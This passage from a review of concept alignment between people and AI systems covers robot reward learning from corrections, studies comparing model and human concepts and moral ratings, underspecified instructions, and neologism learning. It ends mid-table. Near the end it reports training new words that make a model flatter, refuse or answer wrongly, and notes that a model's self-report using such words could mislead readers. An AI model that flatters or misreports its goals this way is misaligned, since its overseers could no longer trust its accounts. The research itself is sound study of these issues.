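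Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, tested the method with human rankings on a real robot. The user wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle, hold a bag of crisps by the edges, and place a fork gently in a bowl. For each task, the method learned a reward from 20 rankings, used it to generate 200 artificial ones, and adjusted the robot's behaviour to fit them. On average across the three tasks, the robot behaved as the user wanted in 67% of trials, up from 27%. Using 100 human rankings directly also gave 67%. With a reward learned in the standard way from the same 20 rankings, the average stayed at 27%. Each task had only 15 trials, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 67% and 27% is large.

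This method is more closely tied to one goal than similarity judgements are. A robot that crushes the crisps and one that drops the bag may both rank far below a careful robot. The network learns from the rankings that both differ from good behaviour, but not necessarily that they differ from each other. If the user later stopped caring about crushed crisps but still minded a dropped bag, the robot might need new rankings to tell the two mistakes apart.

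### Features suggested by a language model

None of these inputs gives the robot a reason for the person's choice. A language model can often infer a likely reason, because its training text includes a lot about what people care about. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses such inferences to hide irrelevant features. The user gives a possibly incomplete description of a task, such as throwing away a can. The system describes the scene in words and prompts a language model to select the features that matter for the task. The robot then learns from a few demonstrations that show only those features. In simulation, the selections resembled those that people designed by hand but took a fraction of the time, and they made the robot less sensitive to accidental correlations.

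This approach can remove a feature but can't add a missing one. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ALGAE, a system that can. ALGAE learns the best reward it can with its current features and finds the trajectory that reward favours. It then gives a language model this trajectory, the person's demonstration and a description of the task, and asks which single feature best explains the difference. If the robot favours a path past a laptop and the person demonstrated a detour, the model might suggest distance to the laptop. The model also writes code to calculate the feature. ALGAE then learns new weights and repeats the process until its preferred trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

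ALGAE came within 1% of the best possible reward in three simulated mazes after the researchers moved the goal. With a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a laptop, it scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). In these simulations, the researchers checked whether two trajectories were close enough by comparing their true features, which a real robot wouldn't know. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could make this judgement instead. But then the owner would again be judging the robot's behaviour, which can look right for the wrong reason.

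Several papers from 2026 address other parts of the problem. *Masked IRL* uses a language model to resolve ambiguous rewards from demonstrations and language, *GIFT* generalises features to match the user's intent, and *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* deals with rewards that depend on context.

### Adding, generalising and removing features

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* argues that one kind of edit is not enough. Its system, FLEX, can make three kinds of change after a correction in words:

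- ADD creates a missing feature, such as distance to the laptop.
- GENERALIZE asks a language model for the intent behind the correction and widens features to match it, for example from the laptop to all electronics.
- MASK removes features that the language model considers irrelevant, such as distance to a bowl.

FLEX always makes the changes in this order so that it can widen a new feature immediately and judge the relevance of every feature in its final form. Once language has determined which features the robot has, FLEX learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each one.

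The first tests of FLEX used simulated grids where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In the kitchen version, the hazards were a stove and a kettle, and a fridge was a distraction. There were seven scenarios, one for every combination of edits. The table shows the average reward, where 1 is the best and 0 the worst. The third method starts with a long list of features and removes those that seem irrelevant, while the last asks a language model for a complete new list in one step.

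| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE (adds only) | Removes only | New list in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and remove | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Remove and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

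ALGAE and the removal method did well when the robot needed only the edit they were built for, but neither scored above 0.83 when it had to generalise. The one-step method had the same language model as FLEX and could make any edit, so its erratic results suggest that dividing the work into separate questions helps.

The individual edits were less reliable than the rewards suggest. In 105 separate trials, ADD made the wrong change in 8.6%, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would produce at least one wrong edit. Some wrong edits may do little harm in a particular scene, because a feature for an object that isn't nearby rarely affects the path.

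#### A series of corrections

A second experiment used a simulated robot arm and a series of five corrections, with different objects on the table each time. In the coffee version, the true preference was to keep the coffee away from all electronics:

1. The table holds only a bowl. The user wrongly thinks it matters and asks the robot to go near it, so FLEX adds a feature for the bowl.
2. A laptop appears, and the user says not to spill on it. FLEX adds a feature for the laptop.
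3. The bowl and the laptop overlap, so the two features pull the robot in opposite directions. The user says to ignore the bowl, and FLEX removes that feature.
4. A phone overlaps the laptop. The robot avoids both, and the user is satisfied.
5. The laptop is gone but the phone remains. The robot has no reason to avoid it until the user objects and FLEX widens the laptop feature to all electronics.

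The robot completes the fourth stage only because the phone is next to the laptop. In this experiment and two similar ones, with a candle near flammable objects and a bowling ball near fragile ones, FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well. The other methods needed more corrections and then got worse, because they accumulated irrelevant features and failed to generalise features they had learned earlier.

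#### Corrections from people

Twelve people then tried FLEX, ALGAE and the removal method, typing five corrections for each. They watched a simulation of the robot's current motion beside the motion they were supposed to teach. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. They rated it significantly higher than the removal method only for understanding their intent. The differences in ease of use and collaboration were not significant. When the researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real robot arm, FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each series.

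The study shows that FLEX can handle people's own wording, including that of the five participants who had little experience with robots. But the researchers chose the preferences, and participants could see the correct motion while they wrote. Most people also share these preferences, such as keeping a lit candle away from tissues. The study therefore doesn't show how well FLEX would learn a preference that the language model wouldn't predict.

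### When common sense gives the wrong answer

The FLEX paper acknowledges that a language model's common sense works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. Suppose the coffee owner has a waterproof phone and worries only about the laptop. FLEX might respond to "Don't spill on my laptop!" by widening the feature to all electronics. If the phone were beside the path of length 10, the robot would then take the detour of length 14 to avoid a spill that the owner doesn't mind.

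This mistake could be awkward to correct, because FLEX has no operation for narrowing a feature. It could add a feature for the laptop and then remove the one for electronics, but the generalising step runs between the two and might widen the new feature again. The language model might avoid this because it receives the earlier corrections, but the experiments include no such case.

The wording of a correction often doesn't make clear how far to generalise it. In two of the kitchen scenarios, the robot started with the same three features and received the same correction, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The researchers expected it to remove the fridge feature in both scenarios, but to widen the stove feature to all heat sources in only one. A person who gives this correction at home may not have thought about the kettle. A robot could find out by asking "Does this apply to everything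 hot?", but FLEX relies on the language model's guess.

FLEX also needs information about the scene beyond the person's spoken-style corrections. In the experiments, each object's description included a list of properties, such as "electronic" for the laptop, and FLEX could generalise only to properties on these lists. The robot's description of the world already contained the concept of electronics, even though its reward had no feature for it. If no list recorded which mugs were precious to the owner, FLEX could not calculate that feature until the owner labelled some examples.

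Some features are hard to put into words even when the robot can measure everything relevant. Bobu and colleagues, for example, used traces to teach a robot about a person's comfort zone, which extends further in front of the body than to the sides. A user could say "don't crowd me" but would struggle to describe the zone's exact shape, so a language model would have to guess it, while a few traces could show it directly. The FLEX researchers similarly limit their claims to slow movements of rigid objects and expect that fast movements or soft materials may need other kinds of input.

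FLEX also learns feature weights only from demonstrations, even when a correction contains information about them. If the owner says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the robot already has the right feature, and the correction is about how much that feature should count.

The researchers compared FLEX only with other methods based on language models, so the results don't show whether it needs less effort than traces or similarity judgements. A correction is quicker to give than 100 judgements if the owner can name the feature and the language model understands it as intended. All the FLEX experiments used GPT-4o, and current models would probably make fewer obvious errors. But even a much better model couldn't work out from general knowledge that this owner's phone is waterproof.

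## Do language models already share human concepts?

The coffee robot had to be taught a term for electronics, whereas a language model has already learned the word from a vast record of how people use it. The model can usually tell that a laptop, a phone and a power drill are electronics and a bowl is not. If robots and software agents can take their goals from such a model, concept mismatch may have been mainly a problem of older systems.

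### The case that the problem has dissolved

A language model learns by predicting the next word in human text, and to do this well it has to pick up many of the distinctions people make. A model that couldn't tell electronics from crockery would predict badly after "I spilled coffee on my laptop, so I". *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) supports this argument. It reports that when models infer concepts from context, they form internal representations that predict people's judgements and correspond to patterns of activity in human brains, even though the models have learned only from text.

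A user can then state a goal in a sentence, name exceptions and object to misunderstandings, instead of labelling hundreds of states or guiding a robot's arm. The systems that edit a robot's features after a correction in words already rely on this. Early evidence suggested that language models also match people on moral concepts, which may seem harder. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 rated 464 moral scenarios, ranging from yelling at a server to harming someone. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

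Perfect agreement would also be too high a standard, because people don't meet it. Rane and colleagues point out that one person may think of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one, yet they understand each other well enough. For concept alignment, they aim to make talking to an AI system work as well as talking to a person. Current models arguably achieve this for a request such as "put the apples in the bowl".

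### Why familiar cases are weak evidence

Rane and colleagues doubt that fluent language is enough to show that a model shares human concepts, and they explain why with a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or a stage in a rabbit's life, and all these meanings fit everything the linguist observes. People can assume that other people mean roughly what they do because humans have similar bodies and experiences. Rane and colleagues argue that this assumption is much less safe with an AI system.

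Quine's argument shows that using a word correctly in the cases seen so far doesn't settle which other cases the concept covers. This applies to people too, so the argument doesn't show that a model's concepts differ from ours. It matters for goals because a system that searches for the best plan may find one that nobody considered when choosing the words.

Suppose the coffee owner uses "electronics" to mean any device that coffee would ruin, while the model's concept is closer to "things with a screen or a plug". Both concepts cover the laptop and the television, but only the owner's covers a hearing aid. The robot can put the cup down in 100 places, each beside a different object. The owner counts 40 of the objects as electronics and the model counts 37 of those and no others, so they agree about 97 of the 100. If the robot chose at random among the 63 places the model allows, it would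 put the cup beside one of the three missed devices about 5% of the time. But if it picks the nearest allowed place, and that place is beside the hearing aid, it will put the cup there every time.

Asking a model to define its terms doesn't settle whether it shares our concepts. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but then often failed to classify examples, produce new ones or edit existing ones. A person who can define a concept can usually apply it, which is why teachers ask for definitions in exams. The models included GPT-4o, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors, but the result is a reason to test a model on cases instead of definitions.

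### Comparing categories and similarities

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 open models with results from classic 1970s psychology experiments, in which people rated how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, for example how good an example of furniture a chair is. The researchers grouped the items by how close their embeddings were in each model. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. With each model's best layer, the groups scored about 0.55 on average for agreement with human categories, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size.

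The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so a model with the same structure should place "robin" closer than "penguin" to "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2. Typicality matters for goals because boundary cases, such as the hearing aid, are usually atypical members of a category.

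Shani and colleagues also measured how efficiently each set of categories compresses the items:

L = I(X; C) + β · (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its group)

I(X; C) is how much information an item's group gives about which item it is. With eight objects in two groups of four, knowing the group halves the possibilities, which is 1 bit. With all eight in one group it is 0 bits, and with each in its own group it is 3 bits. A low L means a few tight groups describe the items well. The models' groups always had a lower L than human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compression while people keep detail that helps them reason flexibly. But part of this result follows from the method. The researchers formed the models' groups with k-means, an algorithm that looks for groups whose items are close to the group's centre, whereas nobody designed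 human categories to score well on L.

A model's embeddings also don't show how it would answer a question. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared answers with internal features on 48 objects. Similarities based on the answers of Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, correlated with people's at 0.70, but those based on its internal features correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, a text-only model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. The weak typicality results may therefore understate what some models could do if asked.

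In their main experiment, Du and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They used about 4.7 million such sets, drawn from 1,854 objects, which people had already judged. From the answers they calculated the 66 dimensions that best predicted the choices, and gave most of them a simple label such as "food-related". People and both models shared 38 of the 66, including electronics. But only people had dimensions for red, white and black, while the models separated vegetables from other food and livestock from wild animals. ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions instead of pictures, which explains some of the difference. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar gap across about 4,442 words.

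Vision models have trouble with broad categories. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also used the odd-one-out task, with images chosen to test three levels of abstraction. They adjusted one model to imitate human judgements, then used it to label many new image sets and trained other models on those labels. The table shows how often the models gave the most common human answer; guessing would give 33%.

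| Level of abstraction | Before training | After training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The models can score higher than people because the target is the majority answer, which individuals often don't give. Before training, one model represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits, which can share their colour, texture or background, but after training it placed them near other animals. "Electronics" is also a broad category whose members look different, so a robot that relies on a vision model without this training may go wrong even if its language model understands the word. Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models before training, but did clearly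 worse than the trained ones.

Training also brought the models' uncertainty closer to people's. For broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. A robot could use this uncertainty to recognize borderline objects and ask its owner about them.

#### Results from newer models

Even strong language models associate different things with abstract words than people do. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated three psychology experiments with 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the models listed whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, emotions and inner states, social content, and verbal associations, then compared the proportions for each word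 with those in people's answers. The best model had an average correlation of 0.37 with people, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models did not reliably match people better. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, so even if AI systems converge on the same concepts, those may not be the human ones.

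The gap was much smaller when the question named the relevant dimension. When models rated how strongly 751 nouns related to each of 14 dimensions, such as emotion or morality, the best model's agreement with people was 0.76, compared with 0.89 between people. Larger models did better. A model may therefore represent a concept's emotional side but not use it unless the prompt mentions it. A user who asks for a "fair" schedule may need to add that nobody should feel overlooked.

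*Hey, guess what* (2026) compared which everyday events people and models consider typical, using 28 combinations of model and prompt. Agreement was mostly low. Only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 on both types of question, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A system's sense of what is typical affects how it fills in the unstated parts of an instruction, since people rarely mention what they consider normal.

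Agreement about which objects are similar is weak evidence of agreement about concepts such as harm or consent. Two people can agree that a scalpel is more like a kitchen knife than like a spoon and still disagree about whether an operation harmed the patient. Whether it did depends on what happened, what the surgeon intended and what the patient had agreed to, none of which is a property of the scalpel.

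### Concepts that carry values

To test whether the 0.95 correlation on moral scenarios reflects shared concepts, Schröder and colleagues changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 scenarios so that the sentence looked almost the same but meant something different. The table shows four of the changes, with average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini. Negative ratings mean the act was judged wrong, and positive ratings mean it was judged right.

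| Scenario and change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to "shame" him, then to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly "neighbor", then an elderly "mosquito" | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying "things for themselves", then "food for their children" | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| To gain information, a person "broke", then "took", a wounded combatant's hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

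In the first three cases, the model's rating barely moved while people's changed by about three points. In the fourth, it moved slightly more than people's. The model may have taken "mosquito" for a mistake, although people saw the same odd sentence. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model, and a current one would probably recognize that shaving someone is harmless. The result is still relevant to how models are tested, because high agreement on familiar scenarios did not predict agreement on slightly altered ones.

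Agreement on a verdict can also hide disagreement about the concepts behind it. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two groups of people (125 and 742) rated the physician's character and motives. Models and people largely agreed about which choices showed good character, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 for the first group. Each correlation is based on only four averages, so it can miss important differences. For example, Llama 3.1 had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper as equally good.

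The models differed from people more clearly on motives. People in the first group rated a physician who reported the fraud as no keener to help others than one who stayed silent (a difference of −0.01 on a six-point scale), but every model rated the physician who reported as keener, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also suspected more hostility towards colleagues in a physician who reported (+0.66), while the models' hostility ratings changed by between −0.38 and +0.49. If a hospital tells an AI system to protect staff who report problems "in good faith", the system might agree with the managers about most reports and still protect a malicious one, because it attributes better motives to people who report than the managers do. Wu and Dreher tested only older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the strongest.

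*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) identifies 65 concepts that current models may be unable to put into words, many of them tied to identity and social group. Earlier studies measured human agreement on 37 of these concepts, and people agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of those 37. A user who relies on such a concept can't count on the model to explain how it understands the term, and may need to use examples or a new word instead.

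For other concepts, humans don't share a single boundary that a model could match. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* found 679 concepts that models could convey better and for which human agreement had already been measured. People agreed poorly on 53% of these. For example, agreement on "balance and freedom from bias" was only 0.21, where 0 is chance. A request for an unbiased summary can therefore fail even if the model's concept is within the normal human range, because the user's concept may be elsewhere in that range.

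### What people leave out of instructions

Even if people and AI systems mean the same things by the same words, people leave part of the goal unstated. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Fifty people watched demonstrations of 15 tasks and, for each one, wrote the instruction they would give another person, for a total of 750 instructions.

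The researchers divided each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination. They measured how many of these parts each instruction mentioned, how many it named directly, and how many events it described separately. For example, "Put the phone and the laptop on the shelf" names all the parts of two events but describes them as one. For tasks with a single event, people used 9.1 words on average, mentioned 95% of the parts and named 89% directly. For tasks with three or more events, they used only 15.8 words, mentioned 74% of the parts, named 27% directly and described only about a fifth of the events separately.

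Xu and Wu then gave three robot models different instructions for the same 120 simulated tasks. The table shows how much each change to the instructions reduced the success rate of the best model, π0.5, compared with an instruction that spelled out every event.

| Change to the instruction | Example | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Identify things by their place in the scene | "the bin on the left" | 2.8 |
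| State the outcome instead of the action | "All yellow objects should be in the left bin" | 4.5 |
| Combine several events under one verb | "Put the yellow mug and bowl in the left bin" | 7.6 |
| Describe a whole set | "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" | 10.4 |
| Leave out what to move or where | "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" | 11.1 |
| State only the purpose | "I want the objects sorted by color" | 15.2 |

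The robot could usually work out which bin was "on the left", but had much more trouble inferring what an owner who wants things sorted by colour expects. Most people would understand all six examples. As tasks got longer, people left more of the steps unstated, and the robots got worse at filling them in.

These losses are large given that the robot succeeded in only 38% of tasks even with the most explicit instruction. On the 50 tasks where describing a whole set was possible, the explicit instruction succeeded in 23.5%, so a loss of 10.4 points was almost half of the successes. The failures that remained with explicit instructions had other causes. Giving the same explicit commands one at a time raised the success rate of another model, π0-FAST, from 8.2% to 19.5%, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in carrying out several steps from one prompt. All three robot models build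 on models trained on human text or images with text, but what those models learned helps a user only if the part that moves the arm uses it.

### Whether models ask about hidden goals

A model that can't infer the rest of a goal could ask the user. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of a person who tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from the current account, triggering overdraft fees that one question about the payment would have prevented.

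To test whether models would ask questions, researchers generated 500 planning problems of five types, such as stacking blocks or controlling planetary rovers. In each, the user had false beliefs about the starting situation and had stated only part of the goal. The model received the stated part, the true situation, the user's beliefs and the plan the user had in mind, and had to list the complete goal. None of the four models asked anything unprompted. But the prompt told them to identify the goal, so they may have asked nothing partly because they were following that instruction.

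The researchers then told three of the models to ask questions, which another language model answered in the role of the user. Gemma 4 found the complete goal in 42% of the block problems, up from 13%, but Qwen 3.5 fell from 52% to 37% on the rover problems. After getting answers, both models more often added goals that the user didn't have. Qwen did this in 36% of its responses, up from 11%. The simulated user sometimes gave false information or simply listed the goals, so the experiment doesn't measure very well how good the questions were or how much a real person's answers would help.

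The tested models were also small and open, with 24 to 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often the best models of late 2026 would ask. In every problem, the user and the model described the world with the same predicates, so the model had to find a missing part of the goal but never a missing concept.

### Repairing a mismatch in conversation

When a user rejects a result, the cause may be unclear to both sides. In Subramonyam and colleagues' example of the poster for a five-year-old, if the client says "make it less childish", the system might change the colours when the problem was the cartoons, or spoil something the client liked. Their framework, *Alignment Games*, aims to repair the interpretation instead of correcting one poster after another. It describes an interpretation by the attributes each side considers relevant, their preferred values, the relations and constraints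 between them, and their priorities. For the poster, the system might show that it is considering colour, lettering and imagery, and the client could then see that it has overlooked the amount of text.

The client can make repairs at three levels. They can add information about the situation ("This will be viewed from across a school hallway"), change how the system approaches the task ("Think of a children's museum, not a birthday party"), or edit the interpretation directly ("Playful doesn't mean busy"). The museum comparison may correct several attributes at once, while a direct edit requires the client to know which attribute is wrong. The client and the system can stop when any remaining differences between their concepts no longer matter for the task.

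Subramonyam and colleagues developed the framework from research on cognition and existing interfaces. They don't assume that the interpretation a system displays matches what happens inside it. A client might therefore correct the displayed interpretation without changing the one that produces the posters, and would find this out only from new posters.

Conversation can also remove a disagreement by changing what the person means. In *What Do You Mean?*, Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to plan a good activity for a visiting friend. A scripted chatbot suggested that "good" meant thrilling, and 15 agreed. It then told them that the friend loved baking and that a local bakery was offering a class, which it described as not thrilling. Twelve of the 15 chose the class. Habibi and colleagues interpret this as a change in the meaning of "good", but these people may have wanted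 to please their friend all along and only learned what the friend liked.

In a second study, 16 people discussed what counts as a good activity or a memorable party with a language model instructed to challenge their definitions and then propose a shared one. Some said it gave them ideas they wouldn't have had, while others found it "forcing" or "assertive". Of the 11 who completed the final survey, four felt that it had lost track of what they meant. The model could reach a shared definition by persuading the person as well as by understanding them. To tell which happened, a designer could record how the person judges several unusual cases before the conversation, then check afterwards whether the model's answers have moved towards those judgements or the person's have moved towards the model's.

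## Can people and models be taught concepts that only one of them has?

People and language models can already communicate many concepts in ordinary words, but not those that only one side has. The coffee robot's owner may be able to pick out the mugs that are too precious for the robot to touch but not say what they have in common. AlphaZero uses patterns that players have no name for to plan chess moves. Researchers have tried to teach such concepts with new words and with examples. They have also attached goals directly to the numbers inside a model, without teaching the concept first.

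### The argument for new words

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should coin words to communicate with machines, as they do to communicate with each other. Dutch speakers, for example, have "gezelligheid" for a warm, sociable cosiness that English speakers need a phrase to describe. A successful word has a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, and few words are as general as "thing" because such words convey so little.

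New words could also guard against the assumption that a model shares a human concept. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment. A label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind researchers that the two concepts only overlap and that they still have to find out where the concepts differ.

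Hewitt and colleagues disagree with people who expect the gap between human and model concepts to close by itself as models grow. They argue that a system with superhuman abilities will have more concepts that people lack. A complete map of a network's circuits, which some people would prefer to a vocabulary, may not be enough to explain the network either. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and the map alone has not explained how the worm works.

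The objection that existing words are enough is stronger. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may be possible for any concept, and defend new words as shorter and easier to combine, as "house" combines into "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title, that we can't understand AI with our existing vocabulary. The coffee owner can say "devices that coffee would ruin", so loses little by lacking a single word for them. A new word would do more than save time only if the owner could recognise the right objects but couldn't state the rule.

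A new word may also not refer to a stable concept. A model that learns a word from examples will attach it to whatever separates the good examples from the bad ones. If all the precious mugs in the examples are blue, the word may come to mean "blue". Hewitt and colleagues concede that new words don't settle whether an explanation reflects the concepts a model actually uses. They count a word as a success if people can do something useful with it, so the test is whether it keeps working in new sentences and cases.

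### How to train a new word

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding before processing it. Neologism learning adds one embedding and leaves everything else alone. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested it on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. To teach a word for "answer in one sentence", they proceeded as follows:

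1. Add a new token, ~singlesentence, and give it a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, in this case "accurate".
2. Freeze all the model's other parameters.
3. Take ordinary questions and add "Give me a ~singlesentence answer." Pair each question with a chosen answer, which a stronger model wrote in one sentence, and a rejected answer, which shows Gemma's usual behaviour.
4. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, to make the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

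The training objective has two parts. Let a be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, and b the same for the rejected answer. Training minimises:

−log σ(β(a − b)) − log σ(βa), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

With β = 0.2, this starts at 1.39. If the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely (a = 5, b = −5), it falls to 0.44. If both become less likely (a = −5, b = −15), a − b is still 10, but the total rises to 1.44. The second part therefore prevents the embedding from succeeding merely by making the rejected answer less likely. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a variant for concepts that people can define, in which the new embedding is trained on a collection of definitions instead of answers.

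Since the rest of the model doesn't change, a user who leaves out the new word gets exactly the old behaviour. An earlier test in the position paper used a new word for "diverse". When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, an earlier Gemma model picked 5 or 7 so often that 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Ten random guesses would find it 69% of the time. Adding the new word to the prompt made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

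In the larger study, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word for each of seven simple concepts, using 700 questions per concept, and tested the words on 100 other questions. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers each word closed. For the short-answer concept, Gemma's usual length was 787 words and the training answers averaged 90, so a result of 105% means answers of about 55 words. The table also shows how well Gemma's descriptions of each new word worked when they replaced it in the prompt.

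| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words worked less well when requests were rephrased or combined two of them. Five of the words closed 101% of the gap on average with the wording used in training, but only 75% with other wordings, such as "Answer in a ~flattery manner." Training with more phrasings and a limit on the size of the embedding raised the 75% to 105%. Requests that combined two new words closed 52% of the gap at first and 54% after this training, although training with more phrasings and no size limit raised this to 76%. This is a significant weakness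 because the advantage of words over descriptions was supposed to be that they are easy to combine.

### Asking the model what its new word means

Gemma could describe the new words when asked, although nobody had told it what they meant. It described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test such descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues introduced plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in the prompt with the model's description of it and measures whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

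Gemma and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, together produced the long descriptions in the table. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini condensed the answers into one instruction. Gemini also received answers Gemma gave without the new word, so it could have inferred part of the word's meaning from the style of Gemma's answers. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word that produces frequent use of "like".

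In an informal experiment, Gemma included "lack" when asked for ten synonyms for the single-sentence word. It also claimed, falsely, that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Adding "Give me a lack answer" cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4, even though Gemini had never encountered the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models in the same way as the word it stands for, though people see no relation between the two.

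Odd phrasing alone doesn't explain the effect, because asking Gemma for a "record" answer left the length at 42.8 sentences. But Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, so they may share the meaning because they were trained similarly. The researchers' claim that people would not understand "lack" in this way is also their own impression. Someone asked for a "lack answer" might guess that something should be left out.

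Plug-in evaluation shows that a description can sound right to a person and still fail. For the word that meant "long answer", Gemma offered "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy", which most people would accept. But asking for a detailed answer made the answers slightly shorter, and the other two synonyms closed only 11% and 13% of the gap. Some synonyms seem to reflect the embedding's starting point more than its training. The embedding for the word that meant frequent use of "like" began as a copy of the one for "single", and the word's synonyms were "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which closed 1% or 2% of the gap.

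A description can also pass the test without matching the concept. The long description of the wrong-answer word scored 127%, higher than the word itself. It called for a random word, a string of characters or a refusal, whereas the training answers were meant to contain factual errors or other flaws. Both kinds of answer count as wrong. The score measures whether a description produces the intended effect on the test questions, but finding out what the word means also requires cases where the description and the word would lead to different answers.

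Machine-only synonyms are also a problem for anyone who relies on a model's account of its goals. If a model reported that it was aiming for "lack" answers, the report could be accurate in the model's usage and still mislead the reader.

### When a new word is better than a sentence

English could already express all seven of these concepts, since the stronger model wrote the training answers after reading instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." The obvious alternative to a new word is therefore to give the model the same instruction. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words with such instructions on Mistral 7B, another small open model. They also compared new words with LoRA fine-tuning, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's existing layers. The table shows how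 much of the gap each method closed for answers under 50 words and for answers suitable for schoolchildren.

| Method | Short answers | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|
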